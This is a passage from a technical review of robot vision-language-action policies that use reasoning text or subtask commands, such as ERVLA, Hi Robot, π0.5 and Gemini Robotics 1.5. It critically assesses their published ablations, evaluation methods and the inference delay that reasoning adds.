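The Xiaomi team first tested how training on more labelled recordings affects a simpler policy, which writes its reasoning and then action tokens, as in the field ablation. Using reasoning dropout, the team added robot datasets with reasoning labels one at a time, then trained the policy on the benchmark tasks. The table shows the average success rate without the extra data and the average change from that rate in percentage points, calculated from the published scores for each suite and track.

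| Labelled data added before the benchmark training | Millions of time steps | LIBERO | VLABench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.4% | 28.1% |
| BridgeData V2 | 1.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Also Fractal, a set of tabletop recordings | 5.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Also recordings from MolmoAct | 6.2 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Also DROID, recordings from many real settings | 21.4 | −2.0 | −3.1 |

More data made this policy worse, and with all four datasets its score fell on all nine test sets, though most of the individual changes are small enough to be chance. The team blames the format, in which chains vary in length and quality and their errors carry over to the action tokens. Dropout did not prevent the decline, although it had limited the damage in the field ablation.

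ERVLA, by contrast, improved steadily on LIBERO-Plus and VLABench with more data. The paper plots this improvement but doesn't report the numbers. A third design, which kept the action expert from influencing the vision-language model, levelled off or improved less.

The result supports using reasoning as a training signal more than as a text prefix, but it does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because each added dataset brought new robots and cameras as well as new text. The published results include no text-then-action policy trained on the same recordings without labels. Part of the text-then-action policy's decline could come from the mixture of robots, which a policy that generates action tokens may handle less well than one with a separate action expert.

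### What ERVLA gains from the labels

The Xiaomi team compared ERVLA with and without the labels, removing one part of the model at a time and keeping the training data the same. All versions trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and were then tested on the altered scenes in LIBERO-Plus.

| Version | LIBERO-Plus | VLABench |
|---|---|---|
| ERVLA | 86.9% | 53.2% |
| Without reasoning labels | 70.8% | 40.9% |
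| Without the candidate predictions | 61.9% | 39.2% |
| Without the candidates, and with no feedback from the action expert | 76.5% | 42.6% |
| Without knowledge truncation | 84.7% | 47.2% |
| π0.5 | 85.5% | 48.1% |

Removing the labels lowered scores by 16 points on LIBERO-Plus and 12 on VLABench. Without labels, the four LIBERO-Plus suites average 69.1%, not the published 70.8%, but this difference barely affects the conclusion. The robot wrote nothing at test time in either case, so the whole gain came from what the network learned in training.

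Removing the candidate predictions hurt performance more than removing the reasoning labels did, even though the version without candidates was trained on every label. Reasoning labels therefore do not guarantee a good policy. The team did not report a version lacking both, so it is unclear whether the labels would help in a design without candidate predictions.

The reasoning labels helped less with language and common sense than with unusual starting poses and familiar tasks. On LIBERO-Plus, the largest gain came when the robot started in an unusual pose, where success rose from 43.2% to 75.3%. Success with reworded instructions rose by only about 15 points. On VLABench, the gain was 17 points on the track closest to the training data and 5 points on the track that requires common-sense inference, where ERVLA scored 44.0%, practically the same as π0.5. The network may have learned more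 about controlling the arm from the movement descriptions and point trajectories in the chain than it learned about the task from the goals and plans. That fits the field ablation, where only text about motion helped on its own.

On LIBERO-Plus, ERVLA scores only 1.4 points higher than π0.5, which also learned to predict subtasks in training. This comparison does not measure the effect of running π0.5 without its subtask step.

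### ERVLA on a real robot

The real-robot trials covered 20 tasks, such as putting toy cars in a drawer and clearing rubbish from a table. The Xiaomi team trained every policy on about ten hours of demonstrations it had collected, and ran each policy five times per task. The tasks fall into four groups of five. The first has clear object names and an uncluttered table, the second adds distracting objects, the third uses indirect instructions, such as "put away the object that is not a fruit", and the fourth requires several steps.

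| Tasks | ECoT | π0.5 | ERVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60% | 97% | 96% |
| Distracting objects | 18% | 45% | 44% |
| Indirect instructions | 10% | 31% | 42% |
| Several steps | 6% | 35% | 38% |
| Published average | 24% | 53% | 55% |

With 100 attempts per policy and success rates near 50%, the gap between two policies has a standard error of about seven points. ERVLA's two-point lead is therefore compatible with anything from a deficit of about 12 points to an advantage of about 16. Its lead on indirect instructions is 11 points, but each policy made only 25 attempts in that group, so the standard error of the gap is about 14 points. The four group scores for π0.5 average 52%, not 53%.

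The team also scored partial progress, with credit for steps such as opening the drawer or choosing the right object. On this measure, ERVLA led 67 to 60 overall and 55 to 38 on the multi-step tasks. It may have completed more intermediate steps without finishing more tasks. The paper gives no measure of variation for these scores.

The trials give little evidence of whether reasoning labels caused any advantage, because the team did not test ERVLA without the labels on the real robot. They are also a weak test of generating reasoning at run time. ECoT did badly, and the team blames its slow generation and errors that carry over from the text to the actions. But ECoT builds on a network from 2024 and failed two in five of the basic tasks, which π0.5 and ERVLA almost never failed, so the older network may also explain its poor results.

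### Reasoning as a target for internal features

Another approach removes the reasoning text from the policy's output. The policy in *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) replaces its written steps with internal vectors, which it still computes at run time. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called latent semantic scaffolding, which computes no reasoning at run time. This method differs from the scaffolding recipe above because the policy never receives the reasoning text as input.

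Their base policy, H-RDT, has 2 billion parameters and learns from recordings of human hands before it learns to control a robot. Li and colleagues add a training stage between the two. They recorded 500 demonstrations of a person adjusting a bottle and had Gemini write an explanation of the physical causes behind each movement. A frozen language encoder turns each explanation into a vector e. While the policy learns to predict the hand's movements, a small extra network g converts each of its 16 internal action vectors z into the same space. An additional loss then rewards similarity to the explanation:

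L = L_flow + 0.1 · (1 − cos(g(z), e))

L_flow is the usual loss for predicting movements, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. The small weight of 0.1 keeps the explanation from overriding the movement. After training, Li and colleagues discard g and the language encoder, so the robot runs the original network with different weights and no added delay.

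The experiment compared a pooled version with a dense one. The pooled version averages the 16 action vectors and matches the average to one explanation for the whole recording. The dense version divides the recording into four phases (approach, grip, rotate and withdraw) and matches each action vector to the explanation of its own phase. The dense version therefore trains a vector in the grip phase on the explanation of gripping rather than on an average of all four phases.

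All policies then trained on 50 robot demonstrations per task in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator for two-armed robots. The table shows success rates over 100 attempts. The human recordings covered only the bottle-adjusting task, so the other two tasks test whether the benefit transfers.

| Added training stage | Adjust a bottle | Shake a bottle | Move a can to a pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 34% | 9.1% |
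| Human recordings, no reasoning | 79% | 45% | 20% |
| Human recordings, pooled explanations | 85% | 39% | 19% |
| Human recordings, dense explanations | 90% | 54% | 26% |

The dense version did best on all three tasks, but its lead over training on the same recordings without reasoning is convincing only on the first task, where it is 11 points, or 2.2 standard errors. On the other two, its leads of nine and six points are each about one standard error. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that the benefit transfers.

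Li and colleagues also tried other uses of the same explanations on the bottle-adjusting task. The policy succeeded 71% of the time when given the explanations as input and 74% when trained to predict their words, compared with 79% when trained on the recordings without reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that training a policy to write reasoning did help, although their text described positions and movements as well as reasons.

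Success fell to 58% when the target was the plain task instruction instead of an explanation. Li and colleagues take this as proof that the content of the explanation matters. But an instruction hardly varies within a task, so matching every action vector to it pushes them all towards nearly the same point, which could damage the policy even if the content of explanations didn't matter.

To see what the loss had changed, Li and colleagues measured how well the internal vectors separate into the four phases. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no separation, the dense version scored 0.047 and the pooled version 0.021. The dense score is about twice the pooled one, but both are close to 0, and they treat the measurement only as supporting evidence. They did not test the method on a real robot or check the quality of the generated explanations.

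### When writing at run time still helps

Generating reasoning text at test time is easiest to justify when the robot meets objects or scenes not covered in training and has time to wait. On the WidowX arm, the ECoT policy succeeded 19 more times with its text than without it. Seven of those additional successes involved new objects, six were on familiar tasks, four involved targets on a raised surface, and two involved easily confused objects. Chen and colleagues observed that without the text, the robot failed mostly by picking up the wrong object or hitting an obstacle. With the text, it drew a box around an unfamiliar object and grasped it, and in another case it raised the arm high enough to clear a platform and a pot.

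They recommend full ECoT when success matters more than speed. For a narrow set of tasks they recommend dropout, which also lets the user turn the reasoning back on. For varied tasks they recommend pre-training, which can also use reasoning labels without recorded actions. Labels from other robots might therefore work too, but they have not tested this. The advice on dropout and pre-training is less certain than the advice on full ECoT because it rests on smaller performance gaps.

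Better labels may reduce the need for a policy to write out its reasoning at test time. In the WidowX trial by Ganai and colleagues, the policy trained on selected fields gained 27 points without writing any reasoning, as much as full ECoT gained here by writing it out. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different tasks and their baselines differed slightly.

A policy that doesn't write out its reasoning also gives an operator no text to correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot replan at run time, because all the reasoning is fixed in the weights. The Xiaomi team sees a similar limit for long tasks, where a robot may have to remember which steps it has finished, recover from a failed grasp or ask for clarification. They suggest that future policies should decide when to write out their reasoning and when to act directly. A useful first step would be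 to test the same trained ERVLA on such tasks with reasoning on and off, since the published results do not include that comparison.

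## Systems that issue their own language commands, as their developers report them

The policies in the previous section learned from reasoning text and then acted without it. Robotics companies have also built systems that keep writing commands for the robot while it works. For example, if the user asks for a clean table, the system writes "pick up the paper cup" and the arm carries out that step. RT-H did something similar with short motion phrases. The newer systems handle chores that last minutes, for which the user specifies only the end result. Most of the evidence about these systems comes from the companies that built them.

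### Hi Robot's two models

Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, describe a hierarchical VLA from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco. It consists of two networks that both start from PaliGemma-3B, a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters. The high-level policy receives the camera images and the user's request and writes a short command. The low-level policy is π0, which turns the command into an action chunk. With I for the images, ℓ for the request, ℓ̂ for the command, q for the positions of the joints and gripper, and A for the chunk, the two steps are

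ℓ̂ ~ p_high(ℓ̂ | I, ℓ)

A ~ p_low(A | I, ℓ̂, q)

The request ℓ does not appear in the second line, so if the user asks for a vegetarian sandwich, the low-level policy receives only a command such as "pick up one slice of bread".

The low-level policy runs often enough to keep the arm moving, while the high-level policy runs once a second because the right next step changes more slowly than the scene does. Shi and colleagues found that this simple timer worked well, though a system could instead wait until it detects that a command is complete. The skills they labelled in the training data mostly last one to three seconds, so the high-level policy runs about one to three times per skill.

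The high-level policy also runs immediately whenever the user types or says something. If the user says "that's not trash" after the robot picks up a bowl, a speech recogniser transcribes the remark, and the policy processes it together with the current images. These show the bowl in the gripper, so the policy can work out what "that" refers to and command the arm to put the bowl back. The policy can also include a reply in its output, such as a confirmation, which the system reads aloud and removes before passing the command on. When the robot has dealt with the interruption, the user can signal that it may return to the original task.

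### Training on invented requests

Recorded demonstrations of people making sandwiches with a remotely controlled robot do not include anyone changing an order partway through, so Shi and colleagues used a large vision-language model to generate user requests. They first split each recording into short skills with labels such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", and a program extracted small corrective movements such as "move the right arm to the left". The model then received the images, the skills completed so far and the label of the current skill, and wrote something a user could have said just before that skill. For the lettuce, it might write "Can you add some lettuce for me?" It also wrote the robot's reply.

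They prompted for several kinds of interaction, including instructions about what not to do, corrections, and constraints such as a dietary restriction. For example, when a customer is lactose intolerant, the robot replies that it will leave out the cheese.

The ECoT labels also came from a model that knew the outcome and wrote text to fit it. In ECoT, however, the policy learns to generate the invented justifications, including their mistakes. In Hi Robot, the invented request is an input. The policy also learns to generate invented spoken replies, but the command it has to generate describes what the operator did next. Even when the request is clumsy, the correct command is still a step that the robot has carried out at least once.

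In these experiments, Shi and colleagues trained a separate high-level policy for each of their three kinds of task, which they say made the comparisons clearer.

### Hi Robot, GPT-4o and flat policies

The three tasks were clearing a table, making a sandwich with up to six ingredients, and collecting groceries from a shelf with a two-armed robot on wheels. Test requests often changed the usual goal. For example, operators cleared everything in the table recordings, but a test request might be to clear only the rubbish or only the yellowish things. Shi and colleagues compared six arrangements, all using π0 to move the arms.

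| Arrangement | What writes the commands | Trained on invented requests? |
|---|---|---|
| Hi Robot | The fine-tuned high-level policy | Yes |
| Hi Robot without invented requests | The fine-tuned high-level policy | No |
| GPT-4o as the high level | GPT-4o, choosing from common skill labels | No |
| Human expert as the high level | A person typing | Not applicable |
| Flat policy | Nothing, as π0 receives the request | No |
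| Flat policy with invented requests | Nothing, as π0 receives the request | Yes |

Each arrangement made 20 attempts per task. A human evaluator who did not know which one was running scored instruction accuracy, the share of commands that fit both the request and the scene, and task progress, the share of objects that ended up in the right place.

Hi Robot beat GPT-4o and the flat policy on both scores in all three tasks, and its average instruction accuracy was more than 40% higher than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o is a much larger model, but it had not been trained on images from these robots. It often lost track once the arm started moving, labelled everything in view as a plate or a spoon, and once output the command "pick up bermuda triangle". The GPT-4o system also split the work between two models, so the split was not enough by itself. The high-level model's commands also had to fit what the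 robot's cameras showed and what the robot could do.

The fairest test of the hierarchy is to compare Hi Robot with a flat policy trained on the same invented requests. The flat policy often went back to clearing the whole table, and it struggled with partial instructions and corrections. Shi and colleagues suggest that Hi Robot did better because it checks the request again at every high-level step. But the flat policy also receives the request each time it produces a chunk of actions, so rereading alone cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that Hi Robot's training targets named the next step, while the flat policy had to infer from movements alone which object the request implied. Size could also matter, since Hi Robot has two 3-billion-parameter networks instead of one. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

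When a person typed the commands, the low-level policy carried them out almost flawlessly, so the errors on these tasks came mostly from choosing the wrong step rather than from failing to perform one.

The blind evaluator makes this one of the more careful company studies, but blinding works less well for the flat policies. Because these policies write no commands, the evaluator had to score their instruction accuracy by guessing what the robot was trying to do. Task progress depends only on where the objects end up, so it is the safer basis for comparing a flat policy with a hierarchy.

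### π0.5: one model in both roles

Shi and colleagues suggested merging the two networks as a next step. Two months later, *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) described a model from the same company that does both jobs, first writing a subtask and then producing actions for it. As in Hi Robot, the action step does not receive the original instruction. Given "clean the bedroom", the model might write "pick up the pillow", and its action expert works from that phrase. The subtask step uses all four of the robot's cameras, including one that faces backward, while the action step uses three. The robot receives 50 commands a second, so each chunk of 50 actions covers one second. The subtask step runs less often than the action step, unlike in the basic form of ECoT, where every action needs a new chain.

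π0.5 learned to write subtasks from two kinds of human labels. First, annotators described the subtasks in every robot recording that had several steps. They also marked the relevant objects with boxes, and in pre-training the model learned to predict the boxes before the subtask. Second, expert users steered a robot with words alone. They chose one subtask command after another while an already trained low-level policy carried them out. These sessions made up only about 11% of the high-level examples for mobile robots, but performance fell significantly without them.

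The second kind of label addresses a weakness that Shi and colleagues admit in Hi Robot, where the training examples are each policy's only source of information about the other's abilities. A person who steers a robot with words soon learns which phrases it can follow, so the recorded commands reflect what the low-level policy can do as well as what the task requires.

### Removing the high-level step from π0.5

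Black and colleagues tested the high-level step on four chores: putting dishes in a sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket, and making a bed. The tests took place in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. Each version made about 10 attempts per chore and earned points for partial success. On the laundry chore, it earned one point for picking up the clothing, another for placing it into or on the basket, and a third for getting it fully inside. The table describes the results in words, as the paper's text does. The paper shows the scores in a chart.

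| Version | Subtask examples in training | Source of the subtask at run time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full π0.5 | Yes | π0.5 | Best |
| Implicit | Yes | None | Second best |
| No high level | No | None | Significantly worse |
| No verbal steering | Yes, except the steering sessions | The model | Significantly worse |
| No web data | Yes | The model | Significantly worse |
| Human expert | Yes | A person | Below full π0.5 |
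| GPT-4 | Yes | GPT-4, choosing from common labels | Worst |

The gap between the full and implicit versions estimates how much it helps to write the subtask while the robot runs, and the gap between the implicit version and the one with no high level estimates how much the model gains from learning to write subtasks. Black and colleagues conclude that a significant portion of the benefit comes from training. This matches what Chen and colleagues found in simulation with ECoT labels, although π0.5 is a much stronger policy and worked in unfamiliar rooms.

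*TacitVLA* points out that the implicit version was trained to act on subtasks but runs with its subtask step switched off. The comparison may therefore overstate the benefit of writing the subtask text at run time, as may the on-and-off test of Gemini Robotics 1.5.

With GPT-4 as the high level, the system did worse than with no high level at all, even though the low-level policy was the full π0.5 model. Adding a high level can therefore hurt performance if it issues bad commands.

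The human expert was meant to provide an upper bound, but the full model scored higher. Black and colleagues argue that the high-level step learns strategies that suit the low-level policy, which a person may not know as well. Chance could also have contributed. If single-attempt scores have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is a guess, the gap between two versions with 40 attempts each has a standard error of about 7 points.

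Results for individual chores are harder to interpret. The paper's appendix describes high-level inference as critical for the drawer and the dishes, where removing it caused a large drop in performance. But it also lists the dishes, along with the laundry, among the chores that depend less on which high-level policy the robot uses. Both statements could be true if almost any source of subtasks is good enough for the dishes, but the drawer is the only chore the appendix describes consistently.

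Black and colleagues also ran π0.5 in three real homes that it had not seen in training. It consistently made progress on chores lasting about two to five minutes, and scored about as well as it had in the mock rooms. These trials show that a system with subtasks can work in an unfamiliar kitchen, but they do not show how much the subtasks helped, because they included no version without them. The paper's comparison with the older π0 does not isolate the effect of subtasks either. Even the improved version of π0 lacked both the subtask examples and the web data, and web data helped π0.5 considerably with unfamiliar objects.

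### Gemini Robotics 1.5: thinking between movements

Google DeepMind's system uses up to three levels of text, which *Gemini Robotics 1.5* illustrates with a request to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. An orchestrator, the vision-language model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, issues an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", and may look up the weather and the traveller's itinerary first. The VLA breaks this instruction into steps that take a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe. It can then describe single movements, such as moving the gripper to the left, before it produces the actions.

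Google DeepMind calls the second and third levels "thinking". The VLA writes a short trace, adds it to its input and then acts, and it repeats this as the task goes on. One part of each published trace names the next step, and the other describes the motion of each arm, hand and wrist, much like the MOVE field in ECoT. The trace is added to the input, so the VLA still has the instruction when it chooses an action, whereas in Hi Robot and π0.5 the generated text replaces the instruction.

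In one example, a humanoid robot was packing objects into a bag. After it grasped a tennis ball, its trace changed from picking up the ball to putting it in the bag, although no separate program had checked the grasp. Later a water bottle slipped from the robot's right hand and landed near its left, and the next trace was an instruction to use the left hand. Google DeepMind presents this as recovery from an error. It is a single published run, though, and a policy without written thoughts can also reach for a fallen bottle.

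Google DeepMind says that thinking improves performance on multi-step tasks because it splits the problem into two easier ones. The model first turns "sort the clothes" into "move the gripper to the left", using the language and vision skills it already has from training on general data. It then turns that phrase into motion, which is a simple mapping.

### Adding an orchestrator

Google DeepMind also tested the VLA on eight longer tasks, with and without an orchestrator. On its own, with thinking on, the VLA made at most 44% progress on any task, while with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the orchestrator it often came close to 80%. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* attributes the gap to the VLA's weaker planning, which results from its smaller size and focus on actions.

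Some of the gap reflects tools more than planning. Three of the eight tasks involved searching the web, for example to sort trash or find foods that suit a person with a nut allergy. The orchestrator could do this, but the VLA on its own could not. Two other tasks required the robot to remember how a scene had looked at the start so that it could restore it. The test compares a whole system with one of its parts, so it does not measure how much of the improvement comes from written commands.

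A second comparison kept the VLA but replaced the orchestrator with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model with no extra training for robots. On the harder tasks, the specialised orchestrator made nearly twice as much progress. Google DeepMind also sorted the failed subtasks by cause.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as orchestrator | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
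| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a subtask too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA could not complete the subtask | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for 16.5 of the 22.5 points between the two systems. Both used the same VLA, but it failed about 17% of the correctly planned subtasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the orchestrator and about 10% with the specialised model. The specialised model may issue commands that are easier to carry out, as π0.5's high-level step seems to do, or the difference may be chance.

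With the stronger orchestrator, wrong plans and failed movements are equally common. Improving only the planner would therefore leave more than half of the remaining failures uncorrected.

### How far the developers' tests can be trusted

Each system's developers chose the robots, collected the demonstrations and wrote the tasks, and the tasks suit the methods. Hi Robot's requests are unusual and change halfway through, and policies trained on simple commands do worst on such requests. Hi Robot's advantage would be smaller for a user who only asks for the table to be cleared.

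Black and colleagues and Google DeepMind both alternated between policies during testing, so that a change in lighting or a worn gripper would affect all of them alike. But alternating does not hide from a grader which policy is running. A grader who expects the new model to win may give it the point when it is debatable whether a blanket lies "very neatly", one of the criteria for making the bed. Hi Robot used a blind evaluator, which guards against this bias better.

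Black and colleagues also excluded attempts they had cancelled because of robot faults, time limits or other causes, though they kept the number of attempts similar across versions. If a slow or erratic policy runs out of time more often, excluding those attempts still raises its average.

Partial credit makes long tasks easier to compare but hides how the robot failed. In the dishes test, a robot can score 50% by lifting all four dishes and dropping each one back on the counter, or by putting two in the sink and never touching the others. Success rates better measure whether a chore got done, and both companies publish them for at least some of their tests.

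Other teams, including the Xiaomi-led team behind ERVLA and the ThinkingVLA team, have tested π0.5 on their own robots as a strong baseline. Their results support the claim that π0.5 is a capable policy. The published comparisons do not test π0.5 with and without its subtask step, so they do not show whether that step explains its performance.

### VLA-OS: the same parts in three arrangements

*VLA-OS* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses some of these problems by comparing three designs built from the same components. The study comes from the National University of Singapore and other universities. All three designs use the same family of vision-language models, with language networks of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and each added network has about 5% as many parameters as the vision-language model.

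| Design | How it plans | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Action-only | No plan | An action network reads the vision-language model's internal states |
| Integrated, implicit | Learns to plan in training but writes no plan at run time | As above |
| Integrated, explicit | Writes a plan first | The action network also reads the plan's internal states |
| Hierarchical | The vision-language model writes a plan | A separate action network receives the images and the finished plan |

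In the hierarchical design, the action network passes no training signal back to the planner. The plans came in three formats: text with the same fields as ECoT; "visual" plans made of location tokens for object boxes, grasp areas and the gripper's path; and an image of the near future. The benchmarks covered LIBERO, furniture assembly, two-armed tasks, a robot hand with fingers, and changes in visual appearance. The team also tested a real robot on a handkerchief, a pair of jeans and a rope.

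Gao and colleagues report that the hierarchical design matched or beat the other designs in task performance, generalisation, and learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, but was slower to train and run. Location tokens and future images worked better than language plans, which agrees with the Xiaomi team's finding that plans and subtasks in words added little on their own. On LIBERO, producing the right movement was consistently harder than producing the right plan, whatever the format.

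The last result seems to contradict Hi Robot, where a person's commands made the low-level policy almost flawless. The tasks explain much of the difference. Planning is easy in LIBERO because the goals are fixed and the plans barely change between attempts. Hi Robot's users made unusual requests and changed their minds, while the arm performed skills it had learned from many demonstrations. With a good orchestrator, Gemini's failures came equally from planning and movement. Whether planning or movement limits the robot depends on the task and on how well each level was trained.

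VLA-OS controls for architecture and data better than the company studies do, but it tests a different kind of hierarchy. Its low-level network is small and receives features from separate frozen models to compensate, whereas Hi Robot's low-level policy is a full VLA as large as its high-level one. None of the VLA-OS benchmarks includes a user who interrupts, and handling interruptions is the main reason Hi Robot has a high-level policy. *TacitVLA* also notes that VLA-OS used a small policy trained from scratch. The VLA-OS conclusions may not carry over to a model such as π0.5, which is pretrained on data from many robots.

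### Subtasks as a memory of the task

A written subtask can also serve later as a record of what the robot has done. If a robot has to press a button three times, the camera image may look the same after the first press as after the second. Black and colleagues say that π0.5 has a fairly short context, and that more memory would help with tasks such as recalling where objects are.

*TacitVLA*, from NVIDIA and its university partners, keeps a list of past subtasks. After each model call, the system adds the subtask it has just written, and every later call receives the whole list. The action expert reads the earlier entries but not the newest one, so the system can write it while the arm is already moving.

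On four counting tasks from RoboMME, a benchmark for robot memory, the policy succeeded 82.7% of the time, against 66.8% for the best previously published result. On four tasks from RMBench, another memory benchmark, it reached 77.5%, against 56.5%. Across the paper's benchmarks, it outperformed the same network without subtask text by up to 17.1%. On memory tasks, this gain combines the effects of the subtask labels and the ledger, because the network without text had neither. In the paper's tests, policies that read the current subtask before acting did no better than those that read only earlier subtasks.

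That last finding goes further than π0.5's ablation, in which writing the current subtask still helped somewhat. Unlike π0.5, the NVIDIA policy never learned to depend on the newest text. The two experiments also used different tasks, and π0.5 was tested in unfamiliar rooms, where a written subtask might matter more.

A ledger can also contain errors, because each entry names the subtask the robot attempted. If the gripper misses the button, the ledger may still list a press, and the robot will stop one press too early unless the images show the mistake.

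### What can go wrong between the two levels

A policy that maps instructions directly to movements can misinterpret the instruction or mishandle the object. A hierarchical policy can make the same errors, and it can also fail in the handoff between levels.

The high-level policy may issue a correct command that the low-level policy cannot carry out. For example, if the low-level policy fails to open a cabinet whose handle is unlike any in the training data, Hi Robot's high-level policy would repeat the command a second later, because its input includes the images and the user's words but no record of failed attempts. A user can help by describing a correction, such as getting lower before grasping, if the low-level policy has learned that movement. Shi and colleagues suggest that future systems should give the high-level policy feedback on how well the low-level policy completes each command.

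The command can also leave out something that matters. A user might ask the robot to clear the table but to be gentle with a cracked plate. If the high-level policy in Hi Robot writes only "pick up the plate", the low-level policy gets no information about the crack unless it is visible. π0.5 has the same limit even though it is one network, because its action step does not receive the user's instruction. The thinking version of Gemini Robotics 1.5 avoids the problem within the VLA by adding the generated text to the instruction, but the VLA still misses the detail if the orchestrator's command leaves it out.

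Systems can also move to the next subtask too early, letting go of an object before it is secure, or too late, trying to grasp something they already hold. The Gemini team tested how well models judge success on recorded robot runs and found that many take so long to answer that the scene has changed by then. In a related problem, π0.5 sometimes opens and closes a drawer several times while putting things away. Each choice may look reasonable from the current image, but the repetition doesn't advance the task.

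A command can also have no effect if the low-level policy ignores it and infers the task from the image. Editing the text while the robot runs can test for this directly, but Black and colleagues used a different check. They placed five objects in front of the robot, with the requested one farther away than the others, so that a policy that ignored the words would choose correctly only about one time in five. π0.5 followed these commands far better than π0, but only slightly better than the improved π0 trained without subtask examples or web data, so the subtask labels helped little on this test. Black and colleagues credit most of the improvement to training on discrete action tokens.

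## The delay that reasoning adds, and ways to reduce it

The high-level policies in the previous section generate only a short command about once a second. A basic ECoT policy generates a whole reasoning chain before every small movement, so it spends most of its running time producing text.

### Measured rates

Chen and colleagues timed policies with OpenVLA's architecture on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The network produced 3 to 4 actions per second without reasoning and 0.3 to 0.5 with an ECoT chain before each action. On an H100, a data-centre GPU, ECoT reached 1 to 1.2 actions per second after they compiled the network for that chip. Most of the gain from compiling came from an 8-bit number format that the 4090 does not support. Compiling gave little speedup to policies that write no text.

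The recipes that skip the text at run time are about three times as fast as ECoT, according to their developers. That ratio compares ECoT on the H100 with direct policies on the slower 4090. On the 4090 alone, direct policies are roughly nine times as fast.

At the midpoints of these ranges for the 4090, the 343 extra tokens that ECoT generates per step add about 2.2 seconds, or roughly 6.5 milliseconds each. At that rate, a 15-token subtask would add about 0.1 seconds and a 120-token object list about 0.8 seconds.

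Other papers report much longer delays for ECoT. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured about twice the delay that Chen and colleagues found, using the same model of graphics card. *Latent Reasoning VLA* also timed ECoT as a baseline for its faster method, as did Gao and colleagues for VisualThink-VLA.

| Measurement of ECoT | Time per action |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, H100, compiled | 0.8–1.0 s |
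| Chen and colleagues, RTX 4090 | 2.0–3.3 s |
| *Latent Reasoning VLA*, A100 | 4.4 s |
| Duan and colleagues, RTX 4090 | 5.0 s in simulation, 5.6 s on a real arm |
| Gao and colleagues, BridgeData V2 | 8.4 s |

The longest reported delay is about ten times the shortest. Hardware explains part of the difference, and chain length and inference software probably explain much of the rest. Even without reasoning, OpenVLA ran at about 6 Hz in its developers' test but 2.9 Hz in one by Gao and colleagues. A claimed speed-up over ECoT therefore depends heavily on which ECoT measurement is used as the baseline.

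### Pauses and stale plans

Suppose a robot takes half a second to execute five actions at 10 Hz, but its network needs two seconds to write the next chain of thought and the actions that follow it.

If the robot finishes all five before it takes a new image, the arm moves for half a second and then stands still for two seconds. It moves a fifth of the time, so a task that needs five seconds of movement takes 25 seconds.

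The robot could instead take the new image when the five actions begin and compute while the arm moves, which would shorten the pause to 1.5 seconds. But it would then plan its next movement from an image that shows the arm where it was before the five actions.

Removing the pause altogether requires a longer chunk. If the robot executes H actions at f actions per second and the network needs T seconds, the arm never has to stop as long as

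H / f ≥ T

Here that means 20 actions per chain. Each image is two seconds old when the arm starts the actions derived from it, and four seconds old when the arm finishes them. A target mug on a belt moving at 5 centimetres per second would have travelled 10 centimetres by the first of those actions and 20 by the last.

Whether the delay lowers the success rate depends on what happens in the scene in the meantime. As Wen and colleagues noted, the LIBERO simulator pauses until the policy responds, so delay there only makes the run take longer. With a real arm, the target can move, a person can reach in, or an object can slip out of the gripper, as Ganai and colleagues observed during ECoT's long pauses.

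Outdated text can cause failures even when nothing else moves, because the robot itself changes the scene. Once the gripper has closed on a mushroom, for example, the stored subtask "move to the mushroom" is wrong. The remedies below that shorten the pause by reusing old text therefore reduce the risk from pausing but add the risk of acting on outdated text.

### Reusing text from earlier steps

A transformer reads existing text much faster than it generates new text, because it can process all the known tokens in one pass but needs a separate pass for each new token. Zawalski and colleagues used this in two ways. In the 5-step version, the policy generates the high-level text, such as the plan and subtask, once every five steps and copies it in between, but it generates the low-level fields at every step. The asynchronous version runs two copies of the policy at once. One keeps updating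 the high-level text, while the other reads the latest high-level text, generates the low-level fields and outputs the action.

The 5-step version ran 24% faster than ECoT with a fresh chain at every step, and the asynchronous version ran 40% faster but needed twice the computing power. Success was 63% with fresh chains, 72% with the 5-step version and 65% with the asynchronous one. With 25 trials each, the standard error of the difference between two success rates is about 13 points, so the test could rule out only a large drop in success. The speedups are modest because the object boxes take up much of the chain and change too often to copy. Freezing the boxes too made the policy 30–50% faster, but success in that variant fell from 69% to 60%.

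Duan and colleagues first measured how much of the text changes from one step to the next. In 1,110 recordings from BridgeData V2, only 8.4% of the plan changed on average. The object list changed far more, partly because the same object received different names at different moments.

Their method, Fast ECoT, splits the chain into its fields and turns each field, and the action, into a separate request. In ordinary ECoT, field i at time t depends on the fields already written at that step:

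r_i(t) ~ p(r_i | o(t), l, r_1(t), …, r_(i−1)(t))

Fast ECoT replaces these with the same fields from the previous step:

r_i(t) ~ p(r_i | o(t), l, r_1(t−1), …, r_(i−1)(t−1))

No request now has to wait for another, so the GPU can process them all at once, and a step takes about as long as generating its longest field. The gripper position needs fewer than 20 tokens, but the object list can need more than 120, so for a chain of 350 tokens the speed-up is at most roughly threefold. To avoid leaving GPU capacity unused when short requests finish before long ones, the system starts a new request as soon as an old one ends. This technique, called continuous batching, is common in software for serving language models.

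In the synchronous version, the robot waits until every field is ready before it moves. In the asynchronous version, it moves as soon as the seven action tokens are done, and the other requests update the stored chain in the background. Neither version needs retraining.

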